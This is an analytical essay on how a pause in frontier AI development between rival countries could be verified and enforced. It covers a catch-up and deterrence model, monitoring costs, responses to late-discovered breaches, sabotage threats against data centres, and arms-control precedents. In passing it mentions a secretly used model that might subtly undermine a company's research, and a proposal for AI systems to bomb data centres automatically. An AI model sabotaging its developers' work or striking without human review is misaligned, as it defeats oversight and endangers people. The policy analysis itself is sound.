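A hidden project with half a million chips might need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, but a rival power that broke an agreement with its whole national programme would need much less time to do damage. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time the other side would have to notice. He imagines that two countries stop improving their AI models while one is six months ahead. He works out how soon the follower could catch up if it secretly resumed, how much monitoring would deter it, and when that monitoring would cost more than they were willing to pay. He offers the result as a test for the pause in *AI 2040* and any similar agreement.

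The pause begins when the leader has a model that can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would take another 18 months to reach the final milestone, a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The 18-month estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, and the equations for progress come from Gan's earlier paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

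### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind when the leader stops needs more than six months to catch up, because part of its speed comes from the leader. Besides doing its own research, the follower copies the leader's methods and trains on the answers of the leader's models. Gan calls this second source of progress diffusion, and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn from the leader, and eventually it advances only through its own research.

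If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a),

where

- T* is the number of months from the leader's halt until the follower draws level,
- G is the gap in capability when the leader halts,
- a is the capability that the follower's own research adds each month,
- δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and
- ln is the natural logarithm.

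For example, suppose the gap is 100 points, and each month the follower's own research adds 3.4 points and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap. The follower therefore starts by gaining 16.7 points a month. If the leader was moving at the same speed before it halted, its 100-point lead equalled six months of progress, but the formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months.

| Months after the halt | Gap | Own research (points a month) | Diffusion (points a month) |
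|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

After six months, almost a third of the gap remains. In Gan's full calculation, the follower's own research speeds up because the follower gets more chips and better models. Diffusion in this calculation closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start.

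The 12 months are an input to the model. The AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that the United States was about four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress came from American models and algorithms. Gan took a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time as his targets and worked out how much diffusion they implied. At constant speeds, diffusion would supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead were four months, and 58 per cent if it were eight.

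There is decent evidence that Chinese models lag American ones by about six months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These comparisons rest mainly on released models, and either side may be using better ones internally.

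The diffusion share is much harder to check. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint congressional report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That is consistent with a large diffusion share, but "much" could mean 50 per cent or 81 per cent, and the difference matters a great deal.

The formula also shows that a leader could gain time by slowing diffusion or the follower's own research. Around these values, a 10 per cent cut in either adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. In the full model, halving the diffusion rate raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Better protection of methods and model weights would help slow diffusion, and controls on chip exports would help slow the follower's research.

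A leader could also slow down without halting. It stays in front as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, which Gan calculates would take only about 0.86 per cent of the leader's compute. But at that speed its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving it no time to react to a surprise.

### Growing compute shortens the window

In Gan's model the response to a breach is to restart development, which works only if the leader restarts before the follower has drawn level. The condition is

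D + L < catch-up time,

so the catch-up time is his version of the exploitation window, W. If the pause is due to end before the response would take effect, the leader restarts on schedule, and only the time until that date counts.

During a pause, companies can keep installing chips to serve their customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that breaks the agreement later therefore starts with more chips and closes the same gap in less time.

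| Months into the pause | Follower's compute | Catch-up time (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 12.00 months |
| 6 | 2× | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 4× | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 8× | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 16× | 5.74 months |

The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. Doubling a, as a year of growth would, cuts T* from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling a again cuts T* to 5.1. The window shrinks more slowly than research speeds up because diffusion in this model does not depend on how many chips the follower has.

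After two years, the leader has less than half the time to act that it had on the first day. Both countries still have the same models, and the leader is as far ahead as it was, so someone watching only the models would not notice the change.

Suppose two countries agree to a 24-month pause and promise to detect any breach within a year, because the follower would need a year to catch up at the time they sign. The follower secretly resumes at month 12, and inspectors establish the breach ten months later, two months sooner than the standard requires. But the follower needed only 8.61 months to catch up, so it has already been ahead for about six weeks.

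A sound standard would have to tighten on a schedule. If the response takes two months, D must be under ten months at the start of the pause, under 6.6 months after one year and under 3.7 months after two. The parties could instead plan a shorter pause or limit the growth of compute, since in this model the window stops shrinking if the follower's compute stops growing.

Doubling every six months is probably too fast for a whole country. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, which matches Gan's assumption, but that the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months since 2024. With a nine-month doubling time, the model gives a window of about nine and a half months after one year and a little over seven months after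 two, instead of 8.61 and 5.74 months.

However, the window would close faster than in the table if methods kept improving elsewhere, because the follower could use them too. Gan's model leaves this out by assuming that both countries stop their research on capabilities, so methods do not improve during the pause unless somebody breaks the agreement.

### How much monitoring deters a breach

A follower that could get away with a breach might still decide against it if the risk of discovery were high enough. To find out how high, Gan gives each outcome a value for each country.

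| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret, and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Surviving is worth 1 to each country. Controlling the outcome is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly unless one gets away with a breach and takes all 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breach is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that commits it.

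Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with a payoff of 1.0, although both would have preferred the pause.

Now suppose that inspectors catch a violator in time with probability p. The other country restarts, and the violator gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Breaking the agreement is no better than keeping it when

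3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5,

which works out to p of at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32 per cent. A cheat stands to gain only 0.7 and to lose 1.5, so a one-in-three risk is enough to put it off.

Gan assumes that findings can happen at any moment, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For a 12-month window, a 32 per cent chance requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Inspectors who would typically take that long to discover a breach can therefore deter one that would succeed within a year.

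Espionage alone would probably fall short of even this. Spies with a 70 per cent chance of finding a secret programme within ten years would have a detection rate of about 0.01 a month, a third of what deterrence requires. But a whole national programme should be easier to find than a few hidden buildings, and the rates from independent sources can be added together. If records, informants and satellites each contributed another 0.01, the total would exceed the threshold.

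### Deterring a breach is different from stopping one

At a detection rate of 0.032 a month, a follower that broke the agreement anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Deterrence works only if the follower weighs the risks and rewards as the model assumes. The follower might want control more than its rival supposes, think the inspectors are incompetent, or have a leader who expects to lose power next year.

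A government that wants to be confident of stopping a breach, whatever the follower is thinking, has to ask for something else. If it will accept a chance β that a breach succeeds, it needs

m ≥ ln(1/β) / w.

For β of 10 per cent and a 12-month window, the required rate is ln(10) ÷ 12, or about 0.19 findings a month, which makes the average wait just over five months. This kind of assurance takes six times as much monitoring as deterrence, and both requirements rise as the window shrinks.

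| Months into the pause | Window | Findings a month to deter (average wait) | Findings a month for a 90% chance of stopping a breach (average wait) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 (31 months) | 0.19 (5.2 months) |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 (22 months) | 0.27 (3.7 months) |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 (15 months) | 0.40 (2.5 months) |

The assurance figures are also safer to plan with, because they depend only on the window and the risk that a government will tolerate. The deterrence figures depend on the values that Gan made up for the outcomes. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, deterring a follower would take a 50 per cent risk of discovery.

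Monitoring at declared data centres could easily meet either requirement if it worked as designed. Shavit's sampling scheme aims for a 90 per cent chance of detection within 30 days, equivalent to a rate of 2.3 detections a month. Detection is harder with undeclared chips, where even a 90 per cent chance within a year would be remarkable.

The purpose of nuclear safeguards was never settled. The IAEA's advisers set a standard for assurance, while the agency defended its system largely as a deterrent. An agreement on AI should specify which purpose its detection system is meant to serve, because a government that expected assurance may consider the system a failure even if it is good enough to deter.

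### What the parties would pay for

Both countries have to accept monitoring, which Gan assumes lowers each country's payoff by 27 units for every finding per month. A joint pause is worth 1.5 units more to each country than a race, so neither will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, findings per month.

At the start, the monitoring needed to deter a breach lowers each country's payoff from the pause by 0.86, to 1.64. That is well above the 1.0 it would get from racing. The payoff after monitoring falls to 1.04 at month 18 and matches the payoff from racing at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. By month 24 it is only 0.70. Monitoring could still deter a breach then, but both countries would rather race.

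| Case | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Base case, immediate response | 18.9 |
| Response takes one month | 14.8 |
| Response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at half the cost, response takes two months | 25.4 |
| Monitoring at double the cost | Never |

With half-price monitoring and an immediate response, the limit comes instead from the planned length of the pause, which is 36 months. After month 31.8, the follower could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the calculation no longer applies.

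Safety research also helps, by making the pause worth more to both countries. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research normally produces half as much as the leader's. If the agreement commits the follower to match the leader and inspectors verify that it does, the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls by about a third in his simulation. The follower could still catch up just as quickly, but both countries would be less tempted to breach the agreement and willing to pay for more monitoring. The benefit disappears if verifying the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

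None of these cases gives assurance that a breach would be stopped. A 90 per cent chance of stopping one at the start of the pause requires 0.19 findings a month. In the base case, the countries would pay for at most 0.056, which gives a 49 per cent chance. The price would have to fall by about 70 per cent before they would pay for a 90 per cent chance, and by more later in the pause. The price of 27 is invented, so these figures don't estimate what real inspections would cost, but they show that two governments could rationally sign an agreement that would probably fail to stop a determined cheat.

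The dates mark when the agreement stops being worthwhile, but it could fail earlier. Even in the first month, each country will race if it expects the other to.

### Rivals closer in strength

The follower in the base case is weak. Four fifths of its progress comes from the leader through diffusion, and its own research achieves only what the leader could with 1.7 per cent of its own compute. Gan also tested followers that rely less on diffusion and more on their own research, all still six months behind the leader.

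| Progress from diffusion at the start | Catch-up time at the start | After 24 months | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (base case) | 12.0 months | 5.74 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 3.55 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.60 months | 2.5 |
| None, with half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | 1.71 months | Never |
| None, with the leader's compute | 4.4 months | 1.22 months | Never |

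With equal compute, the follower closes its six-month gap in 4.4 months, because it repeats the leader's earlier progress with the larger stock of chips that both countries have now. Deterring the follower takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the base case. The countries would never agree to that much monitoring at the base price, but at half the price they could at least start.

Two countries with equally good models are in an even worse position. Whichever one cheats is ahead at once, so the window is zero if any lead is decisive. Gan therefore considers a violator that needs a longer lead to gain anything that matters. If the violator must make as much progress as a country at full speed would in the first 12 months after the starting milestone, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress is enough, the countries never cooperate.

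China is some way from matching the United States' compute, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, though one site can't establish a national ratio. The second and third rows are more worrying, because they differ from the base case only in how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, which nobody has measured. If the true share were 61 per cent instead of 81, the agreement would last eight months instead of 19.

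### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes his results as illustrations, and no government should use month 18.9 as a treaty limit. The result depends much more on some of his assumptions than on others. Doubling the length of the full-speed race from 18 months to 36 moves the limit only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, but if compute doubles every nine months instead of every six, the limit moves to about month 27.

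The values of the outcomes matter more, and there is no evidence for them. If control of the outcome were worth 8 instead of 4, the limit would fall to about month 11. The base case also assumes that each country gets half the control if they race, although a country with a head start would probably get more. If the leader gets 55 per cent, the limit falls to month 10.8, and at 60 per cent it falls to month 2.9. A follower that expects to lose the race has less to gain from sharing control and more from a surprise.

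Gan's game also uses lower chances of catastrophe than his simulation, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. When he puts the simulated risks into the game, the threat to restart stops being believable, because a leader that discovered a breach would rather fall behind than join a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and the countries can cooperate from then until month 10.4. If restarting is the only penalty, deterrence may fail when a race would be most dangerous. Penalties that don't require a race would avoid this problem.

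The agreement does not last at lower risks either. In a version of the model where a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the first day, but the pause is worth less, and at the base price the countries would give it up almost immediately.

The simulation also assumes that danger ends for both countries when one of them reaches the final milestone, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone. On that assumption, a 24-month joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent. If the other country's programme instead carries on and remains dangerous, the chance is 79 per cent with the pause and 99 per cent in an unpaced race. The pause would still be worth having in that case, but catastrophe would remain likely.

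In the model, findings are always true, public and accepted by everyone. Real evidence is often secret or disputed, and only findings that the other parties accept should count towards the 0.032 a month. A false finding could also set off the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. If false findings occurred once every hundred months on average, there would be a 30 per cent chance of at least one during a 36-month pause.

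The base case also includes no time for a response. In the table of limits above, a two-month delay shortens the agreement's lifespan by eight months. Shutting down customer services, reassigning the chips and getting political approval could easily take two months, though a government could shorten the delay by keeping a restart plan ready.

The model is probably too pessimistic in one respect. In it, the follower breaks the agreement with its whole national programme, as if inspectors placed no limit on how many chips it could use in secret. If it could use only a tenth of them, its own research would run about a third as fast, and the simple formula would put the catch-up time at almost 20 months instead of 12. That estimate keeps diffusion at the same rate, which favours the follower, because it also needs chips to use what it copies. Monitoring declared chips would therefore both produce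 findings and lengthen W for anyone who tried to evade it.

The most questionable assumption is that the leader has lost once the follower catches up. Gan tested this with the worst case in his scenario, where the follower cheats from the first day and the leader notices nothing and pauses for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models after a year, but then it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6.

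So if the parties care only about who gets there first, a breach by this follower is never decisive, and even discovering it after three years would be early enough. As Gan says, the shrinking window matters if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance if the follower could use it to attack the leader's networks or data centres before the pause ended. His catch-up time is a deadline for preventing that kind of harm, and it would be a poor guide to when a lead becomes permanent.

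By month 36 the leader's compute has doubled six times, so it covers in 3.6 months what would have taken 18 before the pause. The AI Futures Project calls such unused compute "dry tinder", because it could fuel a very fast takeoff once an agreement collapses. Three years of safety research would make that takeoff less dangerous than it would have been at the start of the pause. But a country that used this compute to recover from a late discovery would leave everyone only a few months to deal with whatever it built.

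## What can still be done after a late discovery

In 1961, diplomats were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought they were neglecting what would happen after they detected one, and said so in an article called "After Detection—What?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that a high chance of detection won't deter a nation that "thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

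*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) lists four consequences that a violator might fear: world opinion might turn against it, the injured country might react politically, that country might take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or it might take military measures that go beyond restoration. Iklé doubted that restoration alone would deter anyone. He summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a violator who escapes notice comes out ahead, and one who gets caught is only back where it would have been anyway.

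Restarting one's own AI programme, the response in Gan's model, is restorative in this sense. The prospect of it can still deter a country from cheating if that country prefers the pause to a race, as both countries do in the model. But a government that signed only to slow its rival down doesn't value the pause, so it loses nothing when the race resumes.

### Four discovery dates

What the other parties can still achieve depends on how far the violator has got.

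| When they find out | What they can still prevent | What they can't undo | Responses that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the run | A finished model | Partly trained versions | Stop the run and seal the saved versions |
| After training, before use | Harmful use | The model's existence | Seal or delete the weights and control the chips |
| During secret internal use | Wider use and a better successor | Research already done, software flaws already found | Cut off inference chips, repair software, resume their own programmes |
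| After wide use | A lasting lead, perhaps | Copies in other hands, harm already done | Catch up, strengthen defences, punish |

Stopping a run doesn't erase the work already done. Suppose a developer starts a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100e, which would take 29 days, and the other parties stop it on day 20. The developer still has the latest saved version of the model. Finishing it would take about 900,000 more chip-days, which 10,000 hidden H100e could supply in three months. The other parties therefore also have to seal the saved versions or keep them away from any large group of chips. They need a way to stop the machines, too. When the parties are states, they must either persuade the violator to stop or be able to disable the chips.

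The interval between training and use may last only hours, because a violator can start using a model as soon as some version works. This interval matters mainly when an agreement imposes a waiting period, or when a developer has crossed a limit by mistake and wants to put things right. Such a developer could delete the weights in front of inspectors, or encrypt them so that using them requires the other parties' consent. A dishonest developer could do the same and keep a copy, which would be easy to hide because a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, fits on a pocket-sized two-terabyte drive.

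Once secret use has begun, the violator also has the results of the model's work. Some results, such as a list of software flaws, take up almost no space and can be used without chips. If the model has been doing AI research at twice the rivals' pace for three months, the violator's lead has grown by three months. Cutting off its chips stops the lead from growing. To cancel the gain, the violator's research would have to stop while its rivals did three months' work, so the other parties may need to restrict the violator and resume their own programmes at the same time.

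They should also start repairing software at once. They could demand the violator's list of flaws, though they couldn't tell whether it was complete. A captured copy of the forbidden model might be more useful, because defenders could run it on the same software and see which flaws it found. Running it would break the agreement's rule against using such a model, so the parties would have to agree on an exception beforehand.

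Once a model is widely used, even an effective order to withdraw it leaves much unchanged. Anthropic still had the weights of Claude Fable 5 after the US government made it withdraw the model, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. Customers may also have built their businesses on the model, so shutting it down could hurt the government's own citizens. The other parties to the agreement might then raise the limit for everyone. This would keep the violator from gaining a lasting lead, but would also give it the looser rule it wanted.

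### Can anyone take back a trained model?

Nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone, but a stored copy does nothing until someone runs it. To use it on a large scale, a violator needs chips that other people can find and shut down.

By the earlier estimate, the chips that trained GPT-4 could run enough copies of it to supply the working hours of 40,000 people. If the other parties shut down 99 per cent of those chips, the rest could supply the hours of only 400. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, estimated in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres. If he is right, a violator that lost access to every large data centre could still use its model, but at roughly a hundredth of the scale.

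The model would also lose its advantage as other models improved. Nine weeks after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was selling a model of the same class to the public. A violator that had stolen or secretly trained an equal of Mythos Preview would have had an exceptional tool for only a few months. The advantage fades only while other developers keep advancing, so under an agreement that freezes everyone, the forbidden model would stay ahead for as long as the freeze lasts.

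The argument for containment is weakest when a model can do serious harm on little hardware. The attacks that GLM-5.3 wrote for Firefox cost roughly $1,000 each. At $2 an hour for each H100e, that would pay for 500 chip-hours, or about 31 hours on 16 chips. MIRI's draft treaty wouldn't require the owner of 16 H100s to register them. Help with designing a biological weapon could take equally little computing, and Kokotajlo names such weapons as the main case in which attackers may have the advantage over defenders. A violator might also use distillation to train a smaller model that keeps the dangerous skill and runs on fewer chips. Shutting down data centres would do very little to stop uses like these, so the other parties would have to find the run before it ended or have their defences ready.

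Some people fear that a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo replies that if a tiny project could get there in two years, the big declared projects could do it in a few months. That is also a reason to worry about the declared data centres, which hold most of the chips. But the small cluster could still be dangerous, especially under a complete halt.

### Deterrence by sabotage

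A government that doubts it can contain a finished model may prefer to wreck the project before it finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They expected governments to threaten such projects with sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

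The threat of sabotage doesn't depend on an agreement or anyone's consent. A saboteur has to convince only itself, which shortens D, and it can prepare the attack in advance, which shortens L. The drawback is that nobody else checks its evidence before it acts.

Critics have focused on whether governments could tell when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China is close to superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that needs few chips. American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, although they had been watching Chinese AI for years. Arnold also expects each side to feel pressure to strike first, for fear that the other is about to. Spying would make this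 worse, since the agents who watch a rival's progress could also steal its methods.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line and that MAIM has no equivalent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly holds that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it. It concludes that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

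Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered several of these objections. They propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. They also think a vague line can still work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. The critic David Abecassis had warned that recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to act. On escalation, they argue that the race itself creates the danger and that agreed warnings and mutual inspection would reduce it.

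The last reply is partly right, since frightened governments might attack data centres even if no one had written a theory about it. But it depends on governments using the warnings and inspections as intended. Iran's case, which Hendrycks and Khoja cite as an example of preemption, is discouraging because the bombing also ended inspectors' access.

Rehman and colleagues, at the think tank RAND, argued that even a credible threat may fail to deter, because a government that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. This is close to Iklé's complaint about restoration. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful without fully deterring the rival, because it forces the rival to spend money on protecting its data centres and may steer it away from the most dangerous methods. If the rival carries on anyway, the others at least learn what it intends.

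A developer that suspected a foreign government of covertly sabotaging its training run might also delay using the resulting model, even if no sabotage had taken place. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that a company automating its research in secret won't want to use a model that might be subtly undermining the work.

### Threatening each other's chips

*AI 2040* proposes making the threat part of a treaty, an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival country. The two countries would also build their new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could seize or destroy the other's new chips without attacking its home territory.

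Destroying the "dry tinder" of compute built up since the deal is meant to put both countries back where they were before it. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, calculates that total compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033, and that each tenfold increase speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks. The paper concludes that even a few days spent on detection or destruction might be too long. The violator could copy its weights and methods out of the data centres just before it lost them, disable the shutdown mechanism, or fly in troops to defend the buildings.

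Forethought's greatest worry is that the injured country would choose not to retaliate. Fear of retaliation discourages the first attack in a nuclear standoff, but here it would discourage the punishment, because a country that destroyed the violator's data centres would expect to lose its own. By the 2030s that could mean losing much of its economy, since robots and chip factories would have to be destroyed too. China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much in the reserves that each country keeps outside the threat. Destroying everything else would therefore leave China much further behind, even if the United States had broken the deal.

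Kokotajlo accepts that the costs of destroying data centres would be huge, and thinks they should be, because he doesn't want governments doing it over a tariff. He thinks a government would go ahead despite the costs if a breach frightened it enough, and would otherwise use ordinary diplomacy. He also argues that public, continuously updated research logs would reveal a breach far faster than monthly audits.

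That is a reasonable answer for breaches that everyone can see and assess. It is less convincing for a violator that falsifies its logs, or for a project that looks only moderately dangerous. Kokotajlo acknowledges the second problem with the example of a future American company that claims to have found a safe route to superintelligence. Other governments doubt the claim, but not enough to wreck their economies over it, so they let the company proceed and hope for the best. His group's greatest concern about the plan is that regulators will approve something that is actually very dangerous.

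Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detected a violation. This would remove the temptation to hesitate, but also the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm. Its safer suggestion is to stop building chips and let progress come slowly from better methods, so that no large stock of unused compute builds up. Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative" but prefers his own version because people can destroy chips, whereas they "can't really uninvent algorithms". After a late discovery, the other parties could therefore reverse a hardware advantage more easily than one in methods, if they were willing to accept the losses.

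### Why governments respond slowly

A government may need months or years to act on evidence it already has. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* describes one source of delay. American officials could only assert that Russia had cheated, because their evidence came from sources too secret to reveal and the treaty offered no way to share it. Evidence from an informant inside a hidden AI project would create the same difficulty, because publishing it might identify the informant.

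Other governments may also distrust the accuser. Iklé thought evidence must strike the public as authoritative and impartial. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to persuade allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using "Yellow Rain", a supposed chemical or biological weapon, in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration later failed to convince critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons. Roberts adds that some governments probably find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to help punish the violator. Countries not threatened by a breach have little reason to help. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, took little interest in North Korea's violations.

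*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a 2021 study by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, poses questions for judging past violations, such as whether the breach was blatant or plausibly ambiguous and whether one country or several responded. One of its four cases is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty on missile defence. The six-year dispute did little damage because the radar was never finished. A covert training run would be over long before a dispute like that was settled.

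Delay can also be sensible, because many alarms will be false. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a breach in any year, and that inspectors detect 90 per cent of breaches and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. These detection and false-alarm rates meet the standard that the IAEA's advisers set for nuclear plants, yet only 27 per cent of the alarms would be real.

If ignoring a real breach does 100 units of harm and responding to a false alarm does C units, a government should act on such an alarm when the chance of a real breach exceeds C ÷ (C + 100). The harm figures below are invented.

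| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Chance of a real breach needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection at short notice | 1 | 1% |
| Temporary shutdown of one site | 25 | 20% |
| Destruction of a country's data centres | 400 | 80% |

At a 27 per cent chance of a real breach, a government should inspect at once and could justify a temporary shutdown, but it shouldn't destroy anything. If a second, independent check of the same accuracy also came back positive, the chance would rise to 87 per cent, but that check might take weeks. The government would have to wait for it if the agreement allowed only one drastic penalty, but could suspend the suspect run in the meantime if the agreement also allowed small, reversible steps.

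In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) recommends graduated consequences of this kind, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes that inspectors who find a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model have supplied "information, not a warning". He also wants a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

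He mainly argues that improving one part of AI verification can worsen another. To judge a training run, inspectors may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could use the same data to learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Better analysis finds more violations, but it also reveals more secrets in harmless-looking records. The inspected country therefore releases less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand stricter inspection, which revives the fear of spying.

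Something similar happened over nuclear testing. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Neither number followed from the science. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. The two countries had other disagreements too, and nobody has yet negotiated an AI agreement in which Daley's loop could be observed. But the loop would tend to lengthen L, because countries that have released as little data as possible will have more to argue about when an alarm comes.

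Daley proposes monitoring systems that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying, and that let the country check what the systems have collected. He also wants both sides to test the equipment together before they negotiate, so that they already agree on how often it makes mistakes. These tests could save time after an alarm, when each government would otherwise choose the error rate that suited it.

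### Punishing a violation long afterwards

Punishment that comes too late to prevent the harm can still influence the next decision to cheat. It works best on a violator that expects to keep trading and negotiating with the other parties. A company may fear fines, the loss of its chip supply or prison for its executives, all of which remain possible after the training run ends. A government that would gain only a modest advantage from cheating may decide that the advantage isn't worth years of sanctions. Other governments will also notice how the violator was punished.

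Iklé wanted the threatened response to go beyond restoration. The injured country would stop relying on negotiated restraint and spend heavily on its own forces, so that the violator might end up worse off than if it had never cheated. He called this a "double sacrifice" because the injured country would have to accept a larger military budget and the risk of a faster arms race. In AI the sacrifice could be greater, because a faster race might itself end in catastrophe. Iklé also doubted that world opinion would keep up the pressure, because "memory is so short". Penalties that begin automatically and last for a fixed period would depend less on sustained public attention.

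A violator may accept the risk of discovery if it thinks the penalty will be bearable. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, warned that Iran might reason this way about a secret attempt to build a bomb. The prospect of outright victory makes the problem much worse, because a violator that wins will be in a position to prevent its own punishment. Suppose it has a chance q of winning outright, gains V if it does, and suffers a punishment P only if it fails. The threat deters it when

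(1 − q) × P > q × V.

If q is 10 per cent, the harm from punishment must exceed a ninth of what victory is worth to the violator. That threshold rises to the full value of victory at 50 per cent and nine times that value at 90 per cent. If victory means control of the world's most powerful technology, other governments may be unable to impose a penalty that large. Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of q, so an overconfident leader may be impossible to deter even if the project would probably fail.

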